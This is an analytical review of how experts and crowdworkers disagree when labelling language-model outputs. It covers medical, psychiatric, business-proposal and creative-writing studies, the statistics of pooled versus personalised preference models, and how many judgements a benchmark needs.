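HealthBench is a benchmark for language models' answers to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. Physicians also checked whether responses met 34 shared criteria. Whether a response meets a criterion is closer to a factual question than which of two responses is better, so one might expect physicians to agree.

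Physicians agreed only moderately on whether responses in HealthBench met given criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and agreed on the other 77% or so. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The observed agreement is a little over a third of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. HealthBench's creators report agreement of 55% to 75%, probably lower because their measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

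Very little of the variation in the labels came from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case and to chance. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The physicians may still have applied different standards, because two physicians can fail the same number of responses while disagreeing about which ones should fail. The 81.8% can't be divided into stable disagreement and label noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Much of it could come from physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

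Some disagreement came from missing information. When a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when the prompt had no marked uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty, possibly because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the answer. A developer could reduce some disagreement by adding details to the prompts, although these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation.

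The analysis also found no sign that physicians graded differently within their own specialty. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician graded, and they acknowledge that this test could have missed a real effect.

An automated grader can match physicians' labels better than another physician does. On a scale where 1 is perfect, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an agreement score of 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. A consistent grader that makes typical judgments will often agree with a randomly chosen physician more than a second physician would, so the higher score isn't evidence of greater medical expertise. Replacing the physicians with that grader would make the labels more consistent but would remove any real differences among the physicians.

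### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models wrote to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. This produced 8,640 ratings.

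The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between responses rather than between raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

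In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different reasons for their scores:

- Psychiatrist A, the most lenient overall, first asked whether a response could hurt someone. A response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy had adequate boundaries.
- Psychiatrist B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold response might stop someone from seeking help.
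- Psychiatrist C, the strictest overall, stressed how little a model knows about a user's culture and circumstances. C gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not directly check whether a psychiatrist would give the same response the same rating twice. But C's explanation fits a pattern that held across hundreds of responses, which is good evidence that C applied a stable standard on boundaries.

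The evidence that the psychiatrists would prefer different responses is weaker. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Differences in strictness are a more likely explanation than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others gave low ones. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, although none of them would prefer any response to another. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together slightly.

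If a developer uses the scores to decide which responses are safe enough to show, C's strictness will change the outcome. If the developer converts the scores into preferences between pairs, C's boundaries scores will mostly produce ties. The psychiatrists didn't choose between responses, so the study can't show how often their choices would conflict.

The paper also describes the harm scores in two incompatible ways, first saying that 5 is the best score on every quality and later that a higher score means more harm. Jafari and colleagues use the second reading to argue that C consistently saw the responses as both more harmful and less helpful. But C gave the highest harm scores, which on the first reading means that C found the responses less harmful than the other experts did.

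The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users, where ratings were on average 0.60 points from their mean, than about responses concerning ADHD, where the average was 0.46. Averaging the ratings could therefore hide the most disagreement where a bad response would be most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and keeping the ratings for each approach separate. They doubt that further discussion would help, since it might only pressure experts into giving up defensible views.

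For boundaries, a simpler solution might be to ask two questions. The first is whether a response reminds the user that it came from an AI, a factual question on which all three psychiatrists could probably agree. The second is whether it should, a policy question that the developer will have to answer whichever way the experts lean.

### Predicting one expert's scores

If experts hold different standards, a developer could try to train a model to imitate each expert. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) with nine experts who had scored business proposals generated from patents. Three were researchers in natural language processing and six worked in information technology. They scored six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness, and the test set contained 438 proposals.

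The researchers asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B for scores without examples, put a few of the expert's scored proposals in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on the expert's scores, or edited it with the model-editing method AlphaEdit. Model editing makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, usually to correct a fact, but here the researchers used it to insert information about the expert's background, along with a few examples.

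The table shows how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert. The last column shows the change when the researchers added the expert's stated criteria to the edit. The bottom row is an illustrative calculation that weights the experts equally.

| Expert | No examples | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Model editing | Change from adding criteria (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
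| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 |
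| Average | 16.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 29.4% | −3.2 |

Fine-tuning had the highest average, but model editing did better for five of the nine experts. Most of these comparisons are too uncertain to show which method is better for a given expert. Expert I's 38.6% matches 27 correct scores out of 70, which has a standard error of 5.8 points. A range of two standard errors either side runs from about 27% to 50%, which includes the 33.7% from fine-tuning.

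The methods also appear to have been tested on different items. Expert I's percentages match 10 out of 70 for the unedited model without examples and 27 out of 70 for editing, but 22 out of 98 with examples in the prompt and 33 out of 98 for fine-tuning. Expert C's percentages fit totals of 43 and 55 in the same way. Comparing editing with the unedited model is therefore reasonably fair, but a small difference between editing and fine-tuning could come from the choice of items.

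Adding an expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Adding both the criteria and the expert's reasoning about example proposals also lowered it for seven, and left the average 5.1 points below editing with background alone. Lin, Hirota and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge they can't fully put into words, and that some may have rationalised their scores, since they described their criteria only after scoring the proposals.

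Both explanations are plausible, but most of the drops were small. The percentages imply that adding criteria reduced the number of correct answers by one to three for six of the seven experts and by eight for expert G. The editing method could also be the problem, because the researchers inserted the criteria with a technique for changing facts. The same text might have been more useful in a prompt. The results are good evidence that a written description of an expert's standards doesn't always help, but not that such descriptions are generally useless.

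Three months later, experts scored some proposals again. They gave the same score 37.5% of the time, one point lower 25% of the time and one point higher 37.5% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. But if the 37.5% match rate is roughly right, a model that matches an expert 38.6% of the time agrees with that expert's earlier scores about as often as the expert does. Much of the remaining disagreement would then be noise that no method could learn.

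The model's accuracy also varied by criterion, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Lin, Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the outside knowledge and value judgments that rating innovativeness requires. But random guessing would beat 4% on any scale of up to 20 points, so the model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low. As with the psychiatrists, the apparently deep disagreement about quality may partly be a difference in how raters use the scale.

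### Experts and general readers

The best recent comparison of expert and crowd preferences on the same pairs is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of creative writing. Its participants were 28 experts from top American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared passages that the experts had written in the style of a famous author with passages by language models, without knowing which was which. Three experts and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair, and experts never judged their own writing.

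In one condition, the models saw examples of the author's work in the prompt. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's books. The first two rows of percentages in the table are illustrative calculations from the paper's odds ratios, and the last two are the paper's own estimates. Kappa measures agreement within each group.

| Method | Question | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Experts' kappa | General readers' kappa |
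|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in prompt | Writing quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Examples in prompt | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | Writing quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the AI passages came from a model prompted with examples, experts and general readers reached opposite conclusions about quality. Training a model on the experts' labels would push it away from the AI passages, while training on the general readers' labels would push it slightly towards them. When the AI passages came from a fine-tuned model, both groups preferred them, so how much experts and general readers differ depends on which responses they compare.

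The paper's odds ratios make the differences look larger. For writing quality with examples in the prompt, the experts' ratio is 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. But their reported probabilities imply that these ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds, so experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

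*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the reasons judges gave at an earlier stage of the same experiment, with 131 general readers. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, while general readers more often mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly describes a group of mostly non-expert readers who value readability and rich language. These differences in what readers value may explain why studies with different judges reach conflicting verdicts on AI stories.

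The experts agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, but agreement doesn't make them right. They had similar training, and the human passages they judged were written by their colleagues. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but carelessness could also explain it. The researchers don't report asking anyone to judge the same pair twice, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

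A large enough group can reach a repeatable verdict even when its members agree only slightly. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, gives a combined reliability of about 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08, and 0.68 for three experts with a kappa of 0.41. Adding general readers can therefore make up for their inconsistency, but it won't make their verdict match the experts'.

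Which group's labels to favor depends on the question. On a factual question, like the earlier one about vitamin D, the informed label should count for more than the majority's. If a novel is meant for the general public, the experts' taste is one among many, and a developer would need a reason to rank it above the readers'.

MultiPref would allow a similar comparison for ordinary chatbot responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject annotated each pair. If experts and crowdworkers each agree more within their own group than with the other group, the two groups probably apply different standards. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, but it combines all four annotators, so we can't use it to compare agreement within and between the groups.

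### Why expert datasets are small

Few people are qualified to give expert labels, and those who are can earn more elsewhere. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $7.50 per label for judging quality ($75 for ten pairs) and $10 per label for judging style. General readers received about $15 an hour. At the lower expert rate, three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, which is at the low end of common dataset sizes, would cost $225,000.

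Developers therefore have to choose between many experts who each do a little and a few who each do a lot. The averages in the table are illustrative calculations.

| Study | Experts | Items | Experts per item | Average labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 responses | 3 | 2,880 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | 29,511 cases | usually 2 | 327 |
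| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 28 writers | 240 pairs | 3 | 51 |

Each of the three psychiatrists gave enough ratings to reveal their habits, but three people are too few to show how common those habits are. C's standard for boundaries might be widespread among psychiatrists who emphasise culture, or it might be C's alone. The HealthBench data include far more physicians, but the average physician gave fewer than ten labels for each of the 34 criteria, too few for a diversity-aware method to learn much about any one physician. Also, 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. Having few raters also makes it harder to detect a benefit from modelling their differences.

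Experts are hard to hire, which can reduce their diversity as well as their number. All 28 writers lived in the United States because the university could not easily pay people without American tax numbers. The three psychiatrists differed in their specialties and the patients they treated, but all had trained at American institutions.

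## How much data per person is needed before modelling differences pays?

The average physician in the HealthBench data gave fewer than ten labels for each criterion, and most Chatbot Arena users leave after two or three conversations. A model fitted to so few labels from one person will mostly learn that person's mistakes and guesses. A pooled model avoids this by learning from everybody's labels, but it ignores differences between people. A developer deciding whether to model those differences needs to know which error is larger, which depends on how many labels each person gives.

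### Pooled, separate and partly pooled estimates

Suppose a developer wants to know how much higher each person scores short answers than long ones. The true difference varies between people with variance τ². Each person gives n labels, and each label measures that person's true difference with noise of variance σ².

The developer could use the overall average for everybody or use each person's own average. If enough people take part to make the overall average almost exact, the expected squared errors are

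pooled estimate: τ²

separate estimate: σ²/n

Pooling ignores the real differences between people, so its error is the size of those differences. A separate estimate contains only noise, which shrinks as the person gives more labels. Separate estimates are therefore better when σ²/n is less than τ², which means

n > σ²/τ²

If σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.05, each person has to give more than 20 labels before separate estimates beat the pooled one. Recruiting more people doesn't lower this threshold. With m people giving n labels each, the pooled error exceeds the separate error by (1 − 1/m) × (τ² − σ²/n), which for any m above 1 is positive only when n is greater than σ²/τ².

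Partial pooling combines the two estimates:

estimate = w × (person's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

The error is smallest when w = n / (n + σ²/τ²), and it then equals (1 − w) × τ². So w is also the share of the pooled error that partial pooling removes. The table uses the same variances as before.

| Labels per person | Pooled error | Separate error | Partly pooled error | Reduction from pooled error |
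|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 91% |

With five labels per person, separate estimates have four times the error of the pooled estimate, but partial pooling still improves on both. In this model, partial pooling helps however few labels each person gives, but below the threshold the gains are small, and a developer has to decide whether they justify the extra work.

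### What the threshold means for preference labels

With preference labels, we might estimate how often a person chooses the shorter of two responses. Suppose the average rate is 60%, and individual rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Most people's rates then fall between 49% and 71%, and the ratio σ²/τ² is about 20.

The threshold falls quickly as people differ more. Suppose 60% of people choose the shorter response nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose it only one time in ten. The variance between people is then 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.09, so even one label per person is enough for separate estimates to beat pooling. Developers can therefore learn about individuals with the fewest labels by using contested pairs. They can use the repeat-label test to estimate the variance between people.

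A large reduction in squared error can also produce only a small gain in accuracy. In the example with a standard deviation of 11 points, a pooled model that always predicts the shorter response is right 60% of the time. If the individual rates follow a normal distribution, partial pooling raises this by about 0.1 points with 5 labels per person and 0.7 points with 20. Even knowing everyone's exact rate would raise it by only 2 points, because most people prefer the shorter response and learning more about them rarely changes the prediction.

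### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation covers one preference, but people also differ in how much they care about qualities such as tone, detail and caution. A developer who estimates each of these separately needs enough labels for each. A reward model trained from scratch on one person's labels has to learn far more than a single number, so it could need hundreds of labels even if people differ a lot.

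The formula for partial pooling also assumes the developer knows both variances and the overall average, but these are uncertain when the dataset is small. With 20 people who each give 5 labels, the estimated average has an expected squared error of 0.0125, a quarter of the variance between people.

Partial pooling moves each person's estimate towards the overall average, which works best when most people are near that average. If people fall into groups with opposite preferences, a developer could instead move each estimate towards the average of the group the person seems to belong to, but would have to find the groups first.

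The model treats all labels as equally informative and equally noisy. In practice, a pair that differs only in spelling gives no information about someone's preferred length, and careless annotators must provide more labels than careful ones. The model also assumes that noise averages out, so it doesn't cover mistakes that a person makes consistently, or the limits of anonymous data that remain even with infinitely many labels.

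### Learning a new user's preferences from a few answers

One way to need fewer labels per person is to learn from everybody which qualities people care about, and from each individual only how much that person values each one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version of this PReF. It gives each response several base scores and combines them differently for each user:

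user's score = weight 1 × base score 1 + weight 2 × base score 2 + …

One base score might measure formality and another conciseness, but the developer doesn't choose them in advance. Training begins with a table of people's choices, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, finds a few patterns that account for most of the choices. The algorithm then trains a neural network to produce the base scores, and adjusts those scores and the users' weights together to fit the labels.

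For a new user, the base scores stay fixed and only the weights, usually six or eight numbers, have to be estimated. For each question, PReF picks the comparison whose answer is most uncertain under its current estimate. With this method, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to randomly chosen questions.

Most of the tests used simulated users. For one dataset, the researchers had GPT-4o play 84 users who each had two preferences, such as for verbose and formal answers. For another, GPT-4o played PRISM participants based on their survey responses. The researchers couldn't use PRISM's original ratings because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers.

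With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF distinguished preferred from rejected responses 10% to 15% better than a pooled reward model, measured by AUROC. Separate reward models for each user performed badly with so few answers, and needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach full performance. This broadly fits the calculation, since separate models need much more data than methods that share information between people.

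PReF could need a quite different number of answers from real people. GPT-4o was probably more consistent than a human annotator, and the researchers built every user in the 84-user dataset from the same seven pairs of opposite traits. Simulated users like these differ greatly from one another, answer with little noise, and by design can be described by a few base scores.

Training PReF's base scores on more data also improved its performance. Larger reward models generally did better, but their advantage shrank as the dataset grew. Shenfeld and colleagues expected both more users and more pairs to help, but they report the results by overall dataset size, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Using more base scores helped too, though with 40 answers per user the gains were small beyond six scores. Each additional base score can capture another difference between people, but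 it also adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers.

In the study's one test with real people, 28 volunteers (25 according to the appendix) compared responses to 30 prompts. The researchers used each volunteer's first 15 choices to learn their preferences, then tested personalised responses against GPT-4o's ordinary ones. Volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some chose them almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

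This shows that base scores learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones. But the volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and may have had similar tastes. The personalised responses were also revisions of the ordinary ones, and a revision to suit the average volunteer might have won nearly as often. The researchers didn't test that, so the 67% measures the benefit of adapting to these volunteers, not of modelling how they differ.

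### Results with real annotators

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests personalised reward models on real labels, including PRISM's original ratings. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), also gives each user a weighted combination of base scores, but a new user's weights start from values learned from other users. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to fit a few of one person's labels, then tests the result on that person's other labels. It then updates the starting values and base scores so that the same small adjustment will work better next time.

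This resembles partial pooling because a user with few labels stays close to the shared starting point. PReF instead pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which represents no preference.

Cai and colleagues used 1,287 PRISM participants with an average of six conversations each, half for training and half for testing. They also used Reddit TL;DR, in which 40 people had each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries. To imitate ordinary users, they trained on only 100 or 150 pairs per person for half of the group and 50 per person for the other half. The table shows the average accuracy per person. LoRe, an earlier method, combines base scores much as PReF does and learns each user's weights separately.

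| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, up to 100 pairs each | Reddit TL;DR, up to 150 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| MRM with a newer reward model's features | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

On PRISM, none of the earlier personalised methods beat the pooled model, and LoRe was 1.4 points worse. On Reddit TL;DR, where each person supplied many more labels, LoRe was half a point better. The calculation predicts this pattern for separately estimated weights, although the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in how many people took part.

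MRM beat the pooled model by a small margin on both datasets. The last row isn't a fair comparison because most of the other methods used features from the older reward model. With the same features, MRM's advantage was 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 to 1.2 points on Reddit TL;DR. Cai and colleagues mark only the results in the last row as significantly better than the best earlier method.

Removing the learned starting point tests partial pooling more directly. Without it, MRM's accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. The base scores alone were therefore not enough for MRM to do better than pooling; each user's weights also had to start from what the model had learned about everyone else.

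In another experiment, the researchers gave each method different numbers of labels from the same new users. Every method became more accurate with more labels. MRM had the largest advantage with very few labels, while LoRe improved noticeably only when there were more. Because the users stayed the same, this is good evidence that more labels per person help.

In PReF, where GPT-4o simulated the users, methods that share base scores produced large gains from a few answers, but on real PRISM ratings they gained half a point at best. People's ratings are noisier than those of simulated users, and many of PRISM's pairs probably contain one response that nearly everybody prefers. The benefit could still be larger for particular users or on contested pairs, since an average over all pairs would hide this.

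### Labels per demographic profile

If individuals give too few labels, a developer could combine the labels of similar people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called DEM-MoE. Like PrefMoE, it is a mixture of experts, but it selects experts using the annotator's identity and demographics as well as the text. What the model learns from one person's labels can therefore help it predict the labels of people with similar backgrounds.

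The researchers tested DEM-MoE on ratings of single texts and conversations, not on preferences between two responses. They conclude that it needs enough ratings for each demographic profile, meaning each combination of details such as age, race, gender and education. As evidence, they contrast a toxicity dataset, which has 213 ratings per profile, with a politeness dataset, which has 44.

The figures for all five datasets support this conclusion only weakly. The totals for politeness and offensiveness seem to be swapped in the paper's data table, because the 3,718 politeness emails, with 6.74 ratings each, make about 25,000 ratings, the total listed for offensiveness. The ratings per profile in the table below are illustrative calculations that correct for this. The demographic effect is the largest coefficient the researchers found when predicting ratings from demographic details. It is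 only a rough guide, partly because the safety ratings used a shorter scale.

| Dataset | Ratings per profile | Largest demographic effect | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 897 | 0.56 | worse than the best model |
| Toxicity | 213 | 2.06 | best for every demographic attribute |
| Politeness | 85 | 1.43 | tied for best on gender and education |
| Offensiveness | 74 | 1.35 | best except on race |
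| Doctors' communication | 16 | 2.53 | best, but tied on gender |

DEM-MoE's results follow the size of the demographic effect more closely than the number of ratings per profile. It did worse on the dataset with the most ratings per profile and very well on the one with the fewest. The calculation suggests this is because a developer gains almost nothing by modelling profiles that hardly differ (τ² close to zero), however many ratings each one has. When profiles differ a lot, 16 ratings each can be enough.

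Xu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.40 between a group's error and its number of annotations. Read literally, this means groups with more annotations had larger errors, the opposite of what they conclude. They may have reversed the sign or measured accuracy instead of error. Either way, five datasets that differ in many respects can't establish a minimum number of ratings.

### Labels per annotator

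A much larger comparison found no clear benefit from having more labels per annotator. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as hate speech, sentiment and politeness. (Perspectivist models predict individual annotators' labels instead of a single correct one.) The researchers compared annotators within each dataset to see whose ratings the algorithms predicted badly.

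Annotators who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. When an annotator's disagreement was one standard deviation higher, the squared error was 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. When the share of texts an annotator had left unrated was one standard deviation higher, the error was only 0.001 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.003. This interval is narrow, so the effect's lack of significance isn't just due to too little data.

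This need not contradict the calculation or the experiment in which Cai and colleagues gave each method more labels, because more labels can make an estimate much better without visibly changing this measure. The algorithms had to predict individual ratings, so their errors included the noise in those ratings. In the earlier illustration, the expected squared error in predicting a new label is 1.040 when the person has given 5 labels and 1.0045 when the person has given 200. The extra labels remove almost 90% of the avoidable error, but the total error falls by only 3%.

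The illustration also shows why disagreement would matter more. Partial pooling works well with few labels for someone close to the average, because the average is a good estimate for them. The expected squared error is 0.008 for a perfectly average person who gives 5 labels, but 0.063 for someone two standard deviations from the average who gives 20.

Some of the annotators who disagreed most may also have been careless. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured disagreement by how often other people gave a different rating, which doesn't separate stable opinions from noise. More labels help a model learn an unusual opinion but don't help it predict random guesses.

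The analysis also gave more weight to annotators with more test ratings. These people usually had many training ratings too, so most of them were probably past the point where extra labels help most. In the illustration, going from 5 labels to 20 removes another 30% of the pooled error, while going from 200 to 215 removes less than 1%.

Xu and colleagues compared datasets, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people within the same dataset. More labels can improve predictions for every annotator even if those who gave the most labels are no easier to predict than the rest. Unlike these two groups, Cai and colleagues removed labels from the same people to see what changed, so their result is better evidence about the effect of adding labels, though it covers fewer datasets.

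Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would make sense if the task is vague, but stricter guidelines could also raise accuracy by removing the differences that the model was supposed to learn.

### What more data doesn't fix

In the largest preference datasets, noise in the overall average is too small to matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a collection of 40 million pairs, most of them from public datasets. People and language models checked part of the collection, and automated filters processed the rest. The researchers then trained their reward models on 26 million of the pairs. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2 of their earlier model with 27 billion. They credit both the quality and the number of the selected labels,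 though the new model also started from a more recent language model.

These are pooled models, and the pooled error in the calculation stays at τ² however many people contribute, even if careful selection removes wrong labels and 26 million pairs determine the average preference very precisely. The automated filters also kept pairs without further checks when an existing reward model was confident about them. Like filtering for large score differences, this is unlikely to help with people with unusual preferences.

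A developer could try to fill gaps in the data with simulated people. Xu and colleagues had language models rate texts as if they were people with particular demographic profiles, and added these ratings to the training data. This helped DEM-MoE on offensiveness and safety but gave little or no benefit on politeness and doctors' communication.

The quality of the simulated ratings may explain the difference. On offensiveness and safety, the best of the four simulators came closer to people's real ratings than a constant guess of the dataset's average, but on politeness and doctors' communication it was further away. Adding many ratings this inaccurate would give each profile more data but make the model represent that profile less accurately.

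Collecting more labels for each text also doesn't guarantee a wider range of opinions. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four content-moderation datasets that used four- or five-point rating scales. Three datasets had between 5.5 and 5.9 annotators per text, but the share of the available ratings that at least one person chose ranged from 35% to 58%. In the dataset with 32 annotators per text, it was 92%. The number of annotators matters, but so does how much they disagree about the texts. In the dataset with the narrowest range, all annotators agreed on 36% of the texts.

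The researchers also counted what they call ghost predictions, in which a language model predicts a rating that no annotator gave. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more confident in these predictions than models with 1 to 1.5 billion.

Ghost predictions are harder to interpret when there are few annotators, because an opinion missing from the data may belong to someone the researchers didn't ask. A model that guessed at random would make a ghost prediction about 8% of the time in the dataset with 32 annotators per text, and 65% of the time in the one with the narrowest range of ratings. Adding annotators makes it easier to tell an unusual opinion from one that nobody holds. But if each new annotator rates only one text, researchers still can't tell from the dataset how any of them would rate another text.

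## Why can a small benchmark miss a real benefit?

A model may have learned from its training labels how people differ and still score no better than a pooled model on a benchmark. Sometimes the benchmark has too few pairs on which people disagree, or labels from too few people, to tell a real gain from chance. Other benchmarks leave those pairs out, or count a correct prediction of a minority preference as a mistake. More test data reduces the uncertainty, but it doesn't fix either of these last two problems.

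### How many judgements a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means they accept a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when two systems are equally good.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for tests in which people choose between two systems' responses. The margin is the distance between a system's true win rate and 50%, leaving out ties:

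judgements needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²)

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A system that wins 60% of the time has a margin of 0.1, so detecting its advantage takes about 196 judgements. Detecting an advantage takes about 785 judgements at a 55% win rate and nearly 20,000 at 51%.

Lee also plots detectability curves, which show how the chance of detecting a difference grows with the number of judgements. For each pair of models, Lee repeatedly draws a sample from the existing judgements, runs a significance test and counts how often the test finds a difference. The table illustrates this relationship with values calculated from the formula.

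| True win rate | 100 judgements | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 7% | 15% | 24% | 81% |
| 55% | 17% | 61% | 89% | over 99% |
| 60% | 52% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Many differences between models can be detected with few judgements. Lee examined 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 judgements each and found a median margin of 32 points, which can be detected with 90% power using 26 judgements. But six of the pairs had margins of 10 points or less, with a median of about 7 points, which takes roughly 500 judgements to detect. Margins of 10 points or less also occurred in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons on a coding platform.

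These comparisons are between separate models, which can differ greatly in ability. Two versions of the same model, one trained on pooled preferences and the other with a diversity-aware method, will probably differ less.

Lee argues that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, make differences easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt. Lee's figures don't clearly support this. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench than in Chatbot Arena (28.5 points compared with 32.1), and a slightly larger share of MT-Bench comparisons were close. Chatbot Arena's prompts also hardly ever repeat, so the variation Lee attributes to prompts includes ordinary noise in the judgements.

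### Contested pairs in a mixed test

Most benchmarks mix contested pairs with pairs on which nearly everybody agrees. Suppose 20% of the pairs are contested, and a diversity-aware method is 5 percentage points more accurate than a pooled model on those and equally accurate on the rest. Its overall gain is 0.2 × 5, or 1 percentage point.

When two systems take the same test, only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If d is the share of such pairs and g is the gain in accuracy, applying Lee's formula to those pairs gives

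pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

As an illustration, suppose the two systems differ in correctness on 10% of all pairs and 30% of contested ones. In the mixed test, a 1-point gain means that the new method alone is right on 5.5% of pairs and the pooled model alone on 4.5%. Detecting this takes

7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,850 pairs

In a test with only contested pairs, the new method alone is right on 17.5% and the pooled model alone on 12.5%. Detecting this takes

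7.85 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 940 pairs

With 1,000 mixed pairs, the researcher has only a 17% chance of detecting the gain. With 1,000 contested pairs, the chance is 82%.

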